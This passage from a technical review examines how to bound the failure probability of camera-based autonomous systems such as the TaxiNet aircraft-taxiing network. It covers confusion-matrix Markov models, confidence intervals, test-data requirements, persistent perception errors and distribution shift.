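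The first step requires a gap between the classes. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of image collections which found that images of different classes are at least 2r apart, where r is three to seven times the radius that robustness studies usually test. Such a gap is plausible between classes like dogs and lorries. The position classes in the taxiing study have no such gap, because photographs taken 1.59 and 1.61 metres to the right of the centre line are almost identical but belong to different classes. If a region contains data with two labels, the model counts the whole region as errors, which is safe but pessimistic.

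Regions without data are a more serious weakness because nobody knows their true label. The model samples the network's predictions there and treats the most common one as the true label. If the network is wrong throughout such a region, the model records no errors.

The main example in both papers, a network that classifies points in a square, gives some reason for concern. Dong and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 regions and estimated an error rate of 0.49%, with almost the same value as the upper confidence bound. The network misclassified 1.8% of the test points. If those points follow the operational profile, both numbers estimate the same quantity and should be close. The treatment of empty regions may explain part of the difference, and so may the smoothing in the second step. (The printed bound is also too tight if the column labelled "variance" really contains variances.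 The paper's formula would then give about 0.88%.)

The space of possible images has too many regions to check them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a sample of regions around images they already have. The result doesn't account for kinds of scenes that nobody has photographed.

A case study with a simulated underwater vehicle connects λ to system safety through a *fault tree*, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. One branch shows how misclassifying an object can lead the vehicle to get too close to underwater equipment. Like overall accuracy, a single λ combines errors that affect safety with errors that do not, so the authors recommend counting only safety-related errors. For a Markov chain like the one in the taxiing study, an analyst would need a separate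 estimate for each combination of true state and wrong report.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In the robot example, the robust network is less accurate on unaltered inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this pattern as common in real networks after adversarial training. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, adversarial training raised the test error on CIFAR-10 from 8.5% to 16.3%. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the error fell from 2.4% to 2.1%.

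The reliability model nevertheless gives the adversarially trained networks higher reliability estimates. It assumes that operational inputs are spread evenly through the region around each known image, as if the camera added random noise. If the camera instead produces images like the unaltered test images, test error is the better measure of reliability, and the normally trained CIFAR-10 network is more reliable.

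Certified training can reduce accuracy even more. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) cites a drop of 35% for certified training and about 5% for a weaker property, which allows up to 10% of the altered inputs near an image to change the classifier's answer.

Some loss of robust accuracy is unavoidable where classes overlap. Zhang and Sun prove upper limits on robust accuracy that follow from uncertainty about the true label, and they note that people disagree about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. The position classes in the taxiing study face a similar limit at their boundaries. If moving the aircraft 10 centimetres changes the image by less than the required radius, then any classifier that switches from "centre" to "right" at the correct point is not robust within 10 centimetres on either side of it. With five classes, the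 strips around the four boundaries cover 0.8 of the 16 metres, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 95% if positions are spread evenly. These failures may matter little, because neighbouring classes often lead to the same action and a slightly late correction is rarely dangerous.

Robustness and accuracy do not conflict in principle when classes are well separated. If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns every input to the class of the nearest real image would be correct on every real image and robust at any radius below r. The difficulty is learning such a classifier from limited data.

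More data and larger networks reduce the accuracy lost in making a classifier robust. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built certifiable networks with one to two billion parameters and found that results kept improving with size. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. They also claim the best results on three smaller collections for both ordinary and certified accuracy.

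The claim shows that designers can improve both measures at once, but it concerns only certifiable networks and does not establish that such a network can match the accuracy of the best unrestricted one. A trade-off also remains within a given design. Brau and colleagues describe a training setting, the temperature, that raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

### From a fooled classifier to a failed system

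Researchers have attacked vehicle cameras in many ways that are very unlike small pixel changes. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 77 papers on the security and robustness of camera systems in autonomous vehicles. The attacks include stickers on objects, projected images, lasers aimed at traffic lights, bright light that blinds the camera and sound that disturbs its lens.

Most certificates do not cover such attacks. Suppose a sticker fills 5 × 5 pixels of a CIFAR-sized image and changes each of the 75 colour values by 0.5. The altered image is then a distance of 0.5 × √75 ≈ 4.3 from the original, about thirty times the radius of 0.141. The robot calculation above therefore applies to an attacker who can make only small changes to the input, and we can infer little from it about an attacker with a sticker.

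The evidence on whether these attacks make vehicles fail is hard to summarise. In their review, Kühr and colleagues found that the attacks vary in feasibility and impact, and that papers make inconsistent assumptions about what an attacker can do. Many papers also overlook stages between the scene and the network that can change the outcome, such as the lens, the sensor and the software that prepares the image. In one test by Kühr and colleagues, a camera mode that captures a wider range of brightness reduced the effect of a blinding attack.

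A fooled classifier does not always cause an accident. In the braking simulations by Dreossi and colleagues, some missed detections caused collisions, while others were harmless because the car was slow enough or its radar had already detected the obstacle. An attack may also have to fool the network on several images in a row. If it needs five and fools the network on 60% of images, it works about 8% of the time when the results are independent. A sticker that stays in view may fool the network on all five images or on none, which could bring the figure close to 60%. To find the probability of a crash, researchers have to test the attack on the whole vehicle or put the resulting error rates into a model of the closed loop.

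## How much test data does the guarantee need?

A safety guarantee usually needs far more test images than an accuracy score does, because it depends on rare errors. PRISM computes exact failure probabilities for the error rates in the model, but engineers estimate those rates from a finite test set. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates come with no statistical guarantee. Engineers therefore need a confidence interval for each error rate and a way to combine those intervals into one for the whole system's failure probability.

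### From one error rate to several

TaxiNet classified 211 of 1,972 right-heading images as left-heading. The usual 95% confidence interval for that error rate is

0.107 ± 1.96 × √(0.107 × 0.893 / 1,972) = 0.107 ± 0.014.

The 95% means that if someone collected many test sets of this kind and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Given the uncertainty in this one entry, the probability of heading failure within two actions could be anywhere from 0.86% to 1.10%, compared with the 0.98% calculated earlier.

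The other entries are uncertain too. On the most likely route to failure, TaxiNet reports "centre" and "left heading" twice in a row, first on the centre line and then to the right of it. The probability of this route is a product of four estimates, each from a different row of the confusion matrices:

0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.93%.

Four 95% intervals would all contain their true values only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴) if their errors were independent. The calculation needs *simultaneous confidence*, a probability of at least 95% that all four do. One way to get this is to allow each interval a 1.25% chance of being wrong, so that the four chances add up to 5%. This raises the multiplier in the formula from 1.96 to 2.50. Multiplying the four lower limits together, and then the four upper limits, gives a range of 0.69% to 1.22% for this route.

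That range is cautious because its ends are calculated as if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, and a standard approximation that allows for this gives a range of 0.80% to 1.06%.

### How FACT combines the intervals

FACT, the tool that calculated the confidence intervals in the taxiing study, automates the cautious method. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, developed the theory behind it. The tool works in four steps:

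1. It derives a formula for the failure probability in which the unknown error rates appear as variables.
2. It calculates simultaneous intervals for each row of error rates. With m rows and an overall confidence of 95%, each row gets a confidence of 0.95^(1/m).
3. It finds the smallest and largest values of the formula over all rates that lie within their intervals and add up to one in each row.
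4. If the user wishes, it searches for a better way to share the confidence between rows, for example by accepting a wider interval for a row that hardly affects the result.

The tool requires the rows to be statistically independent, as Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016) explain in *FACT*. TaxiNet's matrices may not meet this requirement, because every image counts once towards position and once towards heading. Adding up the chances of error, as in the four-row example, does not require independence, and it raises the confidence needed per row only from 98.73% to 98.75%.

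The theory paper illustrates the method with a web application that must handle at least 2% of requests without using two of its servers. The estimate from the observed counts is 3.2%, but the reported 95% interval runs from 1.95% to 4.61%. Because the interval includes values below 2%, it doesn't confirm that the application meets the requirement. The optional search narrows the interval to 2.08%–4.49%, which is entirely above 2%, so the application passes.

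These numbers appear to be wrong because they match a calculation that uses the square of the normal multiplier (5.0) where the paper's formula uses the multiplier itself (2.24). The formula gives about 2.6% to 3.8%, and the application would have passed without a search. If the software contains the same error, its intervals are too wide, which is safer than too narrow. The search could also reduce the true confidence below 95%, because the proof treats each row's share of the confidence as fixed, while the search chooses the shares that give the narrowest interval for the observed data.

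### Where FACT stopped on TaxiNet

PRISM analysed the guarded aircraft over 29 actions in less than 0.1 seconds, while FACT could not get beyond three actions (N = 4) within two hours. FACT's formula can become very large as the horizon grows, and finding the formula's extreme values is a hard optimisation problem. Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation*, say this weakness is common to existing methods when a complex model has more than a few unknown parameters. They divide the Markov chain into fragments, derive a formula for each and combine the results. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that a later version of this method was not yet mature enough for their models.

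FACT also had numerical problems with very small probabilities. The probability that the guarded aircraft aborts is around one in a million, and the intervals for it did not always widen as the confidence level rose. The researchers suspected that the optimisation software was the cause.

Even with three actions, the researchers needed a shortcut, so they deleted every transition that never occurred in the test data. This removes nine of the 34 entries in the unguarded position and heading matrices. In one comparison, it cut the running time from 141 seconds to 6. The only case they could solve both with and without the deletion was the unguarded aircraft's heading failure at N = 3, where the two sets of intervals were almost the same.

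### Errors that never appeared

Deleting a transition treats it as impossible, but the test data show only that it is probably rare. TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 left-heading images as right-heading. If the rate of this error were ε, the probability of seeing none in n independent images would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.14% and n = 2,101, this is about 5%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.14%.

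An error at that rate would raise the probability of the mirror-image route to heading failure, in which the aircraft turns left twice, from 0.0005% to about 0.011%. This increase hardly changes TaxiNet's total of 0.98%, which is consistent with the near-identical intervals in the researchers' comparison.

The same gap matters much more for a safer network. Network A, the hypothetical network from an earlier section that never mistakes a right heading for a left one, had a heading failure probability of 0.013%. If it had made no such mistakes on the same 1,972 right-heading images, its true rate of that mistake could still be up to 0.15%, which would double the failure probability to 0.027%.

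If a network makes no errors on any test image and the unobserved transitions are deleted, the modelled aircraft never leaves the centre line. The interval for its failure probability is then [0, 0], whether the test set has ten images or ten million.

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that engineers could try to prove such errors are impossible by analysing the network. The proof would have to cover every image the camera could take in that state, which is the difficulty the confusion matrix was meant to avoid.

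### The number of images for a rare error

To exclude an error rate above ε with confidence 1 − δ, a tester needs enough error-free images to make (1 − ε)ⁿ at most δ. That gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε.

For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε images. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Error rate to exclude | Error-free images needed | Filming time at 30 images per second |
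|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 seconds |
| 1 in 30,000 | 90,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 28 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3.2 years |

These numbers are for a single true state. The filming times are also far too short, because consecutive video frames are not independent samples. For an error bound of one in a million, a single mistake during the test raises the requirement from 3.0 to 4.7 million images. Greater confidence takes comparatively few extra images. If the network makes no mistakes, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the requirement from 3.0 to 6.9 million.

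Ruling out a high rate requires much less data than measuring a rate precisely. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025), the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε for ruling out a rate above ε, and to 1/ε² for measuring a rate to within ε, if the tester knows nothing about the rate in advance. Blohm's formula for measuring an unknown rate to within one in a million, at 95% confidence, gives about 11 trillion samples.

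For taxiing, the error-rate bound from an earlier section can prove a failure probability below 0.001 over thirty steps only if the error rate is at most 0.0033% in every state. To show this with 95% confidence for all 15 states at once, the tester needs about 171,000 error-free images per state, or 2.6 million altogether. That is about 230 times the size of Boeing's test set.

Testing the whole aircraft could require less data. By the same rule, 3,000 independent thirty-step runs without a failure would support the same claim with only 90,000 images. But that result would apply only to the tested controller. Engineers can reuse a table of error rates when they change the controller, as long as the new controller does not change which images the camera captures in each state.

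### What better accuracy does to the interval

A more accurate network gives an interval that is narrower in absolute terms but wider relative to the error rate. The table shows exact 95% intervals for three networks, each tested on 2,000 images of one state.

| Errors | Measured rate | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 8.7% to 11.4% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.6% to 1.5% | 1.5 |
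| 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% to 0.36% | 3.6 |

The third network made a hundred times fewer errors than the first, but the upper limit on its error rate is only about 32 times lower. The relative precision of the estimated error rate depends mainly on the number of errors in the test, and a good network makes few. So if a developer improves the network and keeps the same number of test images, the error rate that can go into a guarantee improves by less than the measured rate.

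The upper limit also depends on how the interval is calculated. The table uses exact Clopper–Pearson intervals. The simpler Hoeffding interval has a half-width of √(ln(2/δ)/2n), whatever the error rate. For 2,000 images this is 3 percentage points, which would raise the third network's upper limit from 0.36% to 3.1%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval. It also shows that the worst-case width of any such interval shrinks no faster than 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many images.

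A run-time guard reduces both the number of errors and the number of images. In the taxiing study, 1,596 right-heading images passed the guard, and TaxiNet classified 76 of them as left-heading. The guard lowers the estimated error rate from 10.7 ± 1.4% to 4.8 ± 1.0%, but the uncertainty grows from 13% to 22% of the rate. For errors that never appeared, the smaller sample only raises the upper limit on the error rate. TaxiNet classified none of the 1,991 left-heading images that passed the guard as right-heading, so the upper limit for that error rises slightly, from 0.14% to 0.15%. A stricter guard would leave even fewer images.

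The intervals also assume that nobody used the test images to choose the network or the guard. Păsăreanu and colleagues took their guard rules from separate images. If Boeing retrained TaxiNet in response to the confusion matrices, it would need new images to measure the retrained network, because the developers may have tuned it to quirks of the old test set.

### Interval Markov models

It is easier to propagate uncertainty through a long run with an *interval Markov model* than with FACT's formula. Each transition has a range of allowed probabilities, such as 0.09 to 0.12, instead of a single value. The model checker then calculates the highest and lowest failure probabilities that these ranges allow.

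It can do this by working backwards from the end of the run. At each state, it sorts the possible next states by how dangerous they are. To find the highest failure probability, it gives the most dangerous next state as much probability as its range allows, then the second most dangerous, and so on, while leaving every other state at least its minimum. This takes little more computation than the ordinary method and needs no large formula. The bound is looser than FACT's because this calculation lets each error rate take a different value at every step, while FACT treats it as unknown but constant.

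*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* builds such a model from Clopper–Pearson intervals. For each true state, it divides the allowed error probability α equally among the N possible estimates, so that the intervals for that state all hold at once with confidence 1 − α. To get the same confidence across all states, the analyst would have to divide α again by the number of states. The printed algorithm calculates intervals only for estimates that occur in the data, so errors that never occurred need separate treatment here too.

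Combining worst-case limits can make the result more pessimistic than its stated confidence suggests. Suppose a failure requires two errors, neither of which occurred in about 2,000 images. Multiplying the two upper limits of 0.15% gives about 2 in a million. But each limit already allows for an unrepresentative sample, and the images are unlikely to have been equally unrepresentative for both errors. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this effect for the rule of three.

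*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in further calculations, and recommends Bayesian estimates, which combine the data with prior knowledge. These estimates depend on the prior, so a regulator would have to accept the prior before accepting the guarantee. For example, with no errors in 2,101 images, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give expected error rates of 0.048% and 0.024%.

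### Conservative perception models

Confidence intervals leave a second gap, because an error rate can vary within a single state of the model. A detector may recognise an obstacle more reliably at 30 metres than at 35, but a model with one state for that whole range uses the average. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address both gaps for a system that either detects an obstacle or misses it. They build the model in three steps:

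1. They divide the true states into bins, for example by distance.
2. They calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin. For an overall confidence of 95% with 20 bins, each interval needs a confidence of 99.75%.
3. They fit a smooth curve, a logistic regression, to all the data. The difference between the curve's highest and lowest values within a bin is the enlargement, which they subtract from the lower limit and add to the upper one.

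Suppose a detector recognises the obstacle in 56% of 400 images taken between 30 and 35 metres away. The 99.75% interval is about 0.483 to 0.635. In the paper's synthetic experiment, the true detection probability falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.50 at 35. If the fitted curve matches this, the interval widens by about 0.122 at each end and becomes about 0.36 to 0.76.

With 40,000 images and the same share of detections, the interval before enlargement would be only 0.55 to 0.57. This interval contains the bin's average probability but excludes the true probability at both ends of the bin. More data can make an interval more misleading for particular distances, and the third step corrects this. Smaller bins need less enlargement but leave fewer images in each bin, which widens the intervals from the second step.

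The paper's main theorem combines this perception model with a model of the controller and the car that includes every behaviour of the real ones. With at least the chosen confidence, the true probability of staying safe then lies between the lowest and highest values the model checker calculates. For example, an engineer might state with 95% confidence that the car avoids a collision in at least 99% of runs, where the 95% confidence allows up to a 5% chance that the data set was misleading.

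The theorem assumes that the enlargement is at least as large as the true variation within each bin. The fitted curve only estimates that variation, so it could miss a sudden drop in detection at one distance. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theoretical study to future work.

The method's test case was automatic emergency braking, first with a synthetic detector and then in the driving simulator CARLA with YOLO11, a widely used image-recognition network. The data for the CARLA model were 181,000 images from 500 approaches to a parked car at 6 metres per second. The full braking system then ran 500 times, starting from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed in 330 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 62% to 70% for the true crash rate.

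| Perception model | Did its safety range match the CARLA runs? |
|---|---|
| Point estimates | Never |
| Confidence intervals only | Only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals from the fitted curve alone | Not with small bins |
| Confidence intervals with enlargement | With every bin width tested |

Lack of data was not the main reason the point estimates failed. With bins 5 metres wide, each bin would contain about 4,300 images. If the images were independent, that would be enough to estimate the bin's average detection probability to within 2.5 percentage points at the required confidence. The model that used only confidence intervals fully accounted for sampling error and still failed with larger bins.

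The enlarged intervals succeeded partly because they are wide. In the synthetic experiment, the authors call their bounds "quite conservative" for larger bins, and intervals with only 70% of the enlargement still covered the observed safety probability. A wide interval can contain the true probability but be too wide to show that a system meets its requirement. For this braking system, the 500 complete runs were enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 4 percentage points without a model of the detector.

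## What if errors persist or the environment changes?

More test images reduce sampling error, but they cannot correct a model that misdescribes how the machine operates. A Markov chain built from a confusion matrix assumes that errors in successive images are independent given the true state, that the network behaves the same way throughout each discrete state, and that operating images follow the same distribution as the test images. If one of these assumptions fails, the calculated failure probability can be badly wrong even when the matrix describes the test set perfectly.

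### Three misses in a row

Suppose a car crashes if its detector misses an obstacle in three consecutive frames, and the detector misses 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the detector misses all three frames in a given run of three with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, perhaps because of glare. The probability of three misses in a row becomes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1%. The overall miss rate stays at 10% if a miss follows a detection with probability 1/90, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.1. Both detectors therefore have the same accuracy and confusion matrix.

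| Event | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Three misses in a given run of three frames | 0.1% | 8.1% |
| Three misses in a row at some point in 30 frames | 2.5% | 28% |
| At least one miss in 30 frames | 96% | 35% |

The last row shows that persistence can also reduce risk. If a single miss is fatal, the persistent detector is much safer because its misses cluster, leaving more journeys with none. An analyst who assumes independent errors may therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk, depending on how many errors the system can survive.

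Most vehicles are designed to survive a few perception errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software keeps tracking the vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At a 10% miss rate, the probability that the detector misses the vehicle in all 14 frames of a given run is 10⁻¹⁴ if misses are independent, but 2.5% for a detector whose misses tend to persist.

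Simulations support the concern about long gaps. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle. More frequent detection prevented more collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Distance errors probably persist too. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) suggests that a car that overestimates a distance at one moment is more likely to overestimate it at the next.

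### Adding visibility to the Markov chain

An engineer can represent persistence by adding its cause to the state. Let v be the current visibility, R(v, w) the probability that it changes from v to w in one step, and αᵥ the perception abstraction for visibility v. The chain then moves between pairs of physical state and visibility:

P((s, v), (t, w)) = R(v, w) × the sum of αᵥ(s, s′) over all estimates s′ for which f(s, g(s′)) = t.

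For example, suppose a detector misses 2% of frames in clear conditions and 82% when something obscures the view, which happens 10% of the time. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%. If visibility does not change within three frames, the probability of three misses is

0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ = 5.5%.

Errors are independent within each visibility level, but three misses in a row are 55 times as likely as they would be if errors occurred independently at the pooled miss rate. The larger chain still draws errors independently, but under conditions where independence is more plausible.

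This model needs more data. With two visibility levels, the 15-state taxiing model has 30 states and needs two sets of confusion matrices, so every test image needs a visibility label. Estimating the probabilities in R requires continuous recordings, because shuffled photographs do not show how long bad visibility lasts.

A long recording also contains less information than the same number of independent frames. In 10,000 consecutive frames, the persistent detector from the first example produces about 1,000 misses, but they form only about 100 separate gaps. This correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated miss rate by 17, so the recording estimates the miss rate only as precisely as about 590 independent frames would. A confidence interval calculated without accounting for the correlation is about four times too narrow.

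### Why another photograph may not help

A system that rejects an image can take another, as the guarded version of TaxiNet does. Whether this helps depends on what caused the error. *The missing link* (2021) develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving. In its example of locating an oncoming car, it treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, whereas an error caused by the car's reflective surface recurs in every frame.

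The visibility example shows how much a controller can overestimate the value of repeated photographs. Suppose an obstacle is present 20% of the time and the detector never raises a false alarm. After one "clear" report, the probability of an obstacle is 2.4%. After three, a controller that assumes independent errors calculates 0.025%. If visibility was the same for all three photographs, the probability is actually 1.4%. The two extra photographs reduce the risk by less than half, but the controller's estimate falls by a factor of about 100.

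If something completely hides an obstacle from a camera, more photographs from the same viewpoint will not reveal it. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for repeated observations to reduce a robot's uncertainty about a fixed scene: the relevant facts are visible at some minimum rate above zero, and the predictions made when they are visible consistently favour the truth. If the obstruction persists, the robot would do better to change its viewpoint or use a different sensor.

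### Differences within one state

An average error rate for a discrete state can also be misleading, because the aircraft's movements determine which part of the state it is in. Suppose a network misreads 5% of images from the middle of the centre class and 40% of those from near its edges. If 10% of the test images come from near the edges, the error rate in the matrix is 8.5%. But an aircraft that has just returned to the centre class is near an edge, where the network's error rate is 40%. The model also doesn't record which side the aircraft came from, although that affects where it goes next.

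Cleaveland and colleagues' enlarged intervals, described in the previous section, allow for variation in the error rate within a state. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* handles uncertainty in movement by dividing the state space into tiles and allowing every tile that the machine might reach next from the current one. The model checker then uses the worst of these possibilities.

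Tile size can determine how strong the guarantee is. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The minimum probability of success was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide, 69.5% with 0.75-unit tiles and 99.98% with 0.5-unit tiles. The agent's perception was the same in each case. The guarantee is weak with large tiles because the model then includes movements that the agent could not actually make.

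The method computes the possible movements from each tile using only the tile's corners. This finds all of them only if the most extreme movements start at corners. A neural controller might choose a different action in the middle of a tile, so the method could miss some movements.

### A separate model for each condition

Distribution shift can occur when the mix of lighting conditions changes, even if the network behaves the same in each condition. TaxiNet estimates headings much more accurately in bright images than in dark ones, and its overall heading accuracy implies that about 43% of the test images were bright. That overall accuracy is far too high an estimate for an aircraft that taxis only at night.

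TaxiNet also makes different kinds of mistakes in the dark. When the aircraft was centred and straight, TaxiNet classified 964 bright images correctly and misclassified 44 as centred but heading left, an error that triggers a needless right turn. In the dark, it classified 499 images correctly and made that error on 621.

Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate Markov chain for each condition. A *scenario* is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. The model checker reduces each scenario to a summary with two parts:

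- b(s), the probability of failing during the scenario from starting state s;
- A(s, t), the probability of surviving it and ending in state t.

In two consecutive scenarios, the aircraft can fail during the first, or survive it and fail during the second. The combined failure probabilities are therefore b₁ + A₁b₂, and the combined survival probabilities are A₁A₂. Once the computer has calculated each scenario's summary, it can combine the summaries in any order by multiplying matrices.

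| Light during two 20-step scenarios | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

These figures apply if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight. The pooled model draws new lighting at every step, although real lighting doesn't change that quickly. For a mixture of 43% all-bright and 57% all-dark journeys, the separate bright and dark figures average about 33%, close to the pooled result. But the pooled result is ten times too high for a bright journey and far too low for a dark one.

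### Combining conditions in an unknown order

Engineers may not know when the light will change. Watson and colleagues' main rule covers this case with a condition φ on where the aircraft is likely to be. Suppose that, whenever φ holds at the start of any scenario on the list, the scenario fails with probability at most ε and φ holds again for the aircraft that survive. Then any sequence of k scenarios, in any order, fails with probability at most

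1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

Their small example has two safe states, from which a scenario fails with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. The condition φ is that neither state has more than a 70% share of the probability. The worst permitted start is 70% in the riskier state, which gives a failure probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 17%. Among the survivors, the shares are 58% and 42%, so φ still holds. Two scenarios therefore fail with probability at most 1 − 0.83² = 31%, compared with an exact value of 30% for that start. (The paper claims a bound of 15% for one scenario, which is wrong for the 70% start.)

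For TaxiNet, the rule's conditions provably hold with ε = 0.306 for any order of bright and dark scenarios. The bound reaches 84% after five scenarios, so it gives little assurance for a long journey. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be 0.01, and the bound is then 9.6% after ten scenarios.

Another case study used a simulated F1Tenth race car, a small vehicle that senses the track with a laser scanner. Each scenario was a left turn, a right turn or a straight section. With a start similar to the aircraft's, the failure probability was up to 33.8% for four left turns and up to 6.9% for four right turns. On straight sections, the model could never fail from suitable starting positions. This result is less certain than it looks because it depends on the assumption that errors missing from the test data are impossible.

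The summaries for TaxiNet took 79.56 seconds to compute on a laptop. Using PRISM directly took 481.692 seconds for a sequence of 64 bright scenarios, but only about 7 seconds for a sequence of two. The new method therefore saves time when sequences are long or when engineers compare many of them.

The method can represent conditions that last for a whole scenario, such as darkness. Within a scenario, it still assumes independent errors and uniform behaviour in each state, so glare during a bright scenario remains a problem. Engineers must also list every relevant condition in advance. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes, such as dusk, to future work.

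### Weakening the guarantee when new data disagree

When engineers have data from the new environment but do not want to rebuild the model, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* offers a way to test whether the old guarantee still applies. Suppose a model checker has used the interval model from the previous section to prove that the system meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − β. The engineers then estimate how likely it is that the new error probabilities lie within that model's ranges. This lets them state, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system in the new environment meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − β.

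For one true state s, let n₁ to n_K count how often the network gives each of its K possible estimates in the new data. The confidence for that state is

1 − γ(s) = the probability that p lies within the ranges for s, where p ~ Dirichlet(1 + n₁, …, 1 + n_K).

Here p is the unknown list of report probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution describes how plausible each list is given the data, assuming all lists were equally plausible beforehand. A computer draws many lists from this distribution and calculates the share that falls within the ranges.

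Take a detector with only two possible reports. Suppose the old guarantee covers miss rates from 6% to 15%, and the engineers collect 100 images with obstacles in the new environment. The formula gives:

| Misses in 100 new images | Confidence that the old model applies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 15 | 45% |
| 25 | under 1% |

The bound β stays the same in every row, and only the confidence in it changes. With 25 misses, the engineers learn that they should not rely on the guarantee, but not what the new failure probability is.

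In the first row, confidence is almost zero for a detector that makes no mistakes in the new environment, because its miss rate is probably below the range in the old model. The method tests whether the new environment matches the old one, so confidence can fall when the detector does better as well as when it does worse. If fewer misses can only make the system safer, the engineers could extend the range down to zero without weakening the safety bound. Confidence for a detector with no misses would then be almost 100%.

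Low confidence can also result from too little data. For example, one miss in ten images matches the old miss rate, but the confidence is only 37%.

Combining the confidences for individual states is harder, because the theorem about new environments requires all the error probabilities to lie within their ranges at once. The paper suggests using the lowest confidence among the states as a cautious summary, but the probability that all states conform can be much lower. If 576 states each conformed independently with probability 99%, the probability that all did would be 0.3%. The experiments use the median instead, which can be high even if nearly half of the states do not match the model. The reported confidence is therefore useful for detecting a change, but it is not the confidence that the theorem requires.

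The waypoint experiment tested the method on four data sets from the original environment and ten from environments with a bias in the estimated waypoint. The median confidence was 65% to 78% for the original data sets and zero for all ten others. The agent always succeeded in the original environment, but its success rate in the biased ones ranged from 50.5% down to 2.5%. The experiment excluded smaller biases because it was unclear whether the old guarantee still held under them. The results therefore show that the method detects severe shifts, but not how well it handles the moderate ones that engineers are more likely to overlook.

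The agent's perception errors were generated randomly, without a camera or network. A second study used a network that estimates a simulated car's position from noisy images. The car had to climb a hill within 200 steps. The model checker proved a success probability of at least 99.91% from two starting points, both near the goal, with the car already moving towards it at or near its maximum speed. The validation data had the same noise level as the original data, so they did not test a shift in the data.

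### Which assumptions researchers state

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveyed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. In its account, a property proved for a model also holds for the real machine if the assumptions hold for that machine. An assumption in this sense must be disprovable by observation. "No distribution shift" qualifies, because engineers can compare operating data with test data.

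The survey gave each assumption one or more labels, which fall into four groups:

| Type of assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Modelling, such as how the model simplifies the system | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as the environment and faults | 19.0% |
| Physical, such as the starting state and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting feasibility or performance. Li and colleagues conclude that authors often leave the link between reliable perception and safety implicit. The labelling may partly explain the lower share for safety, since the broad label for model simplifications can cover assumptions about sensing. The sample also probably over-represents modelling and verification papers.

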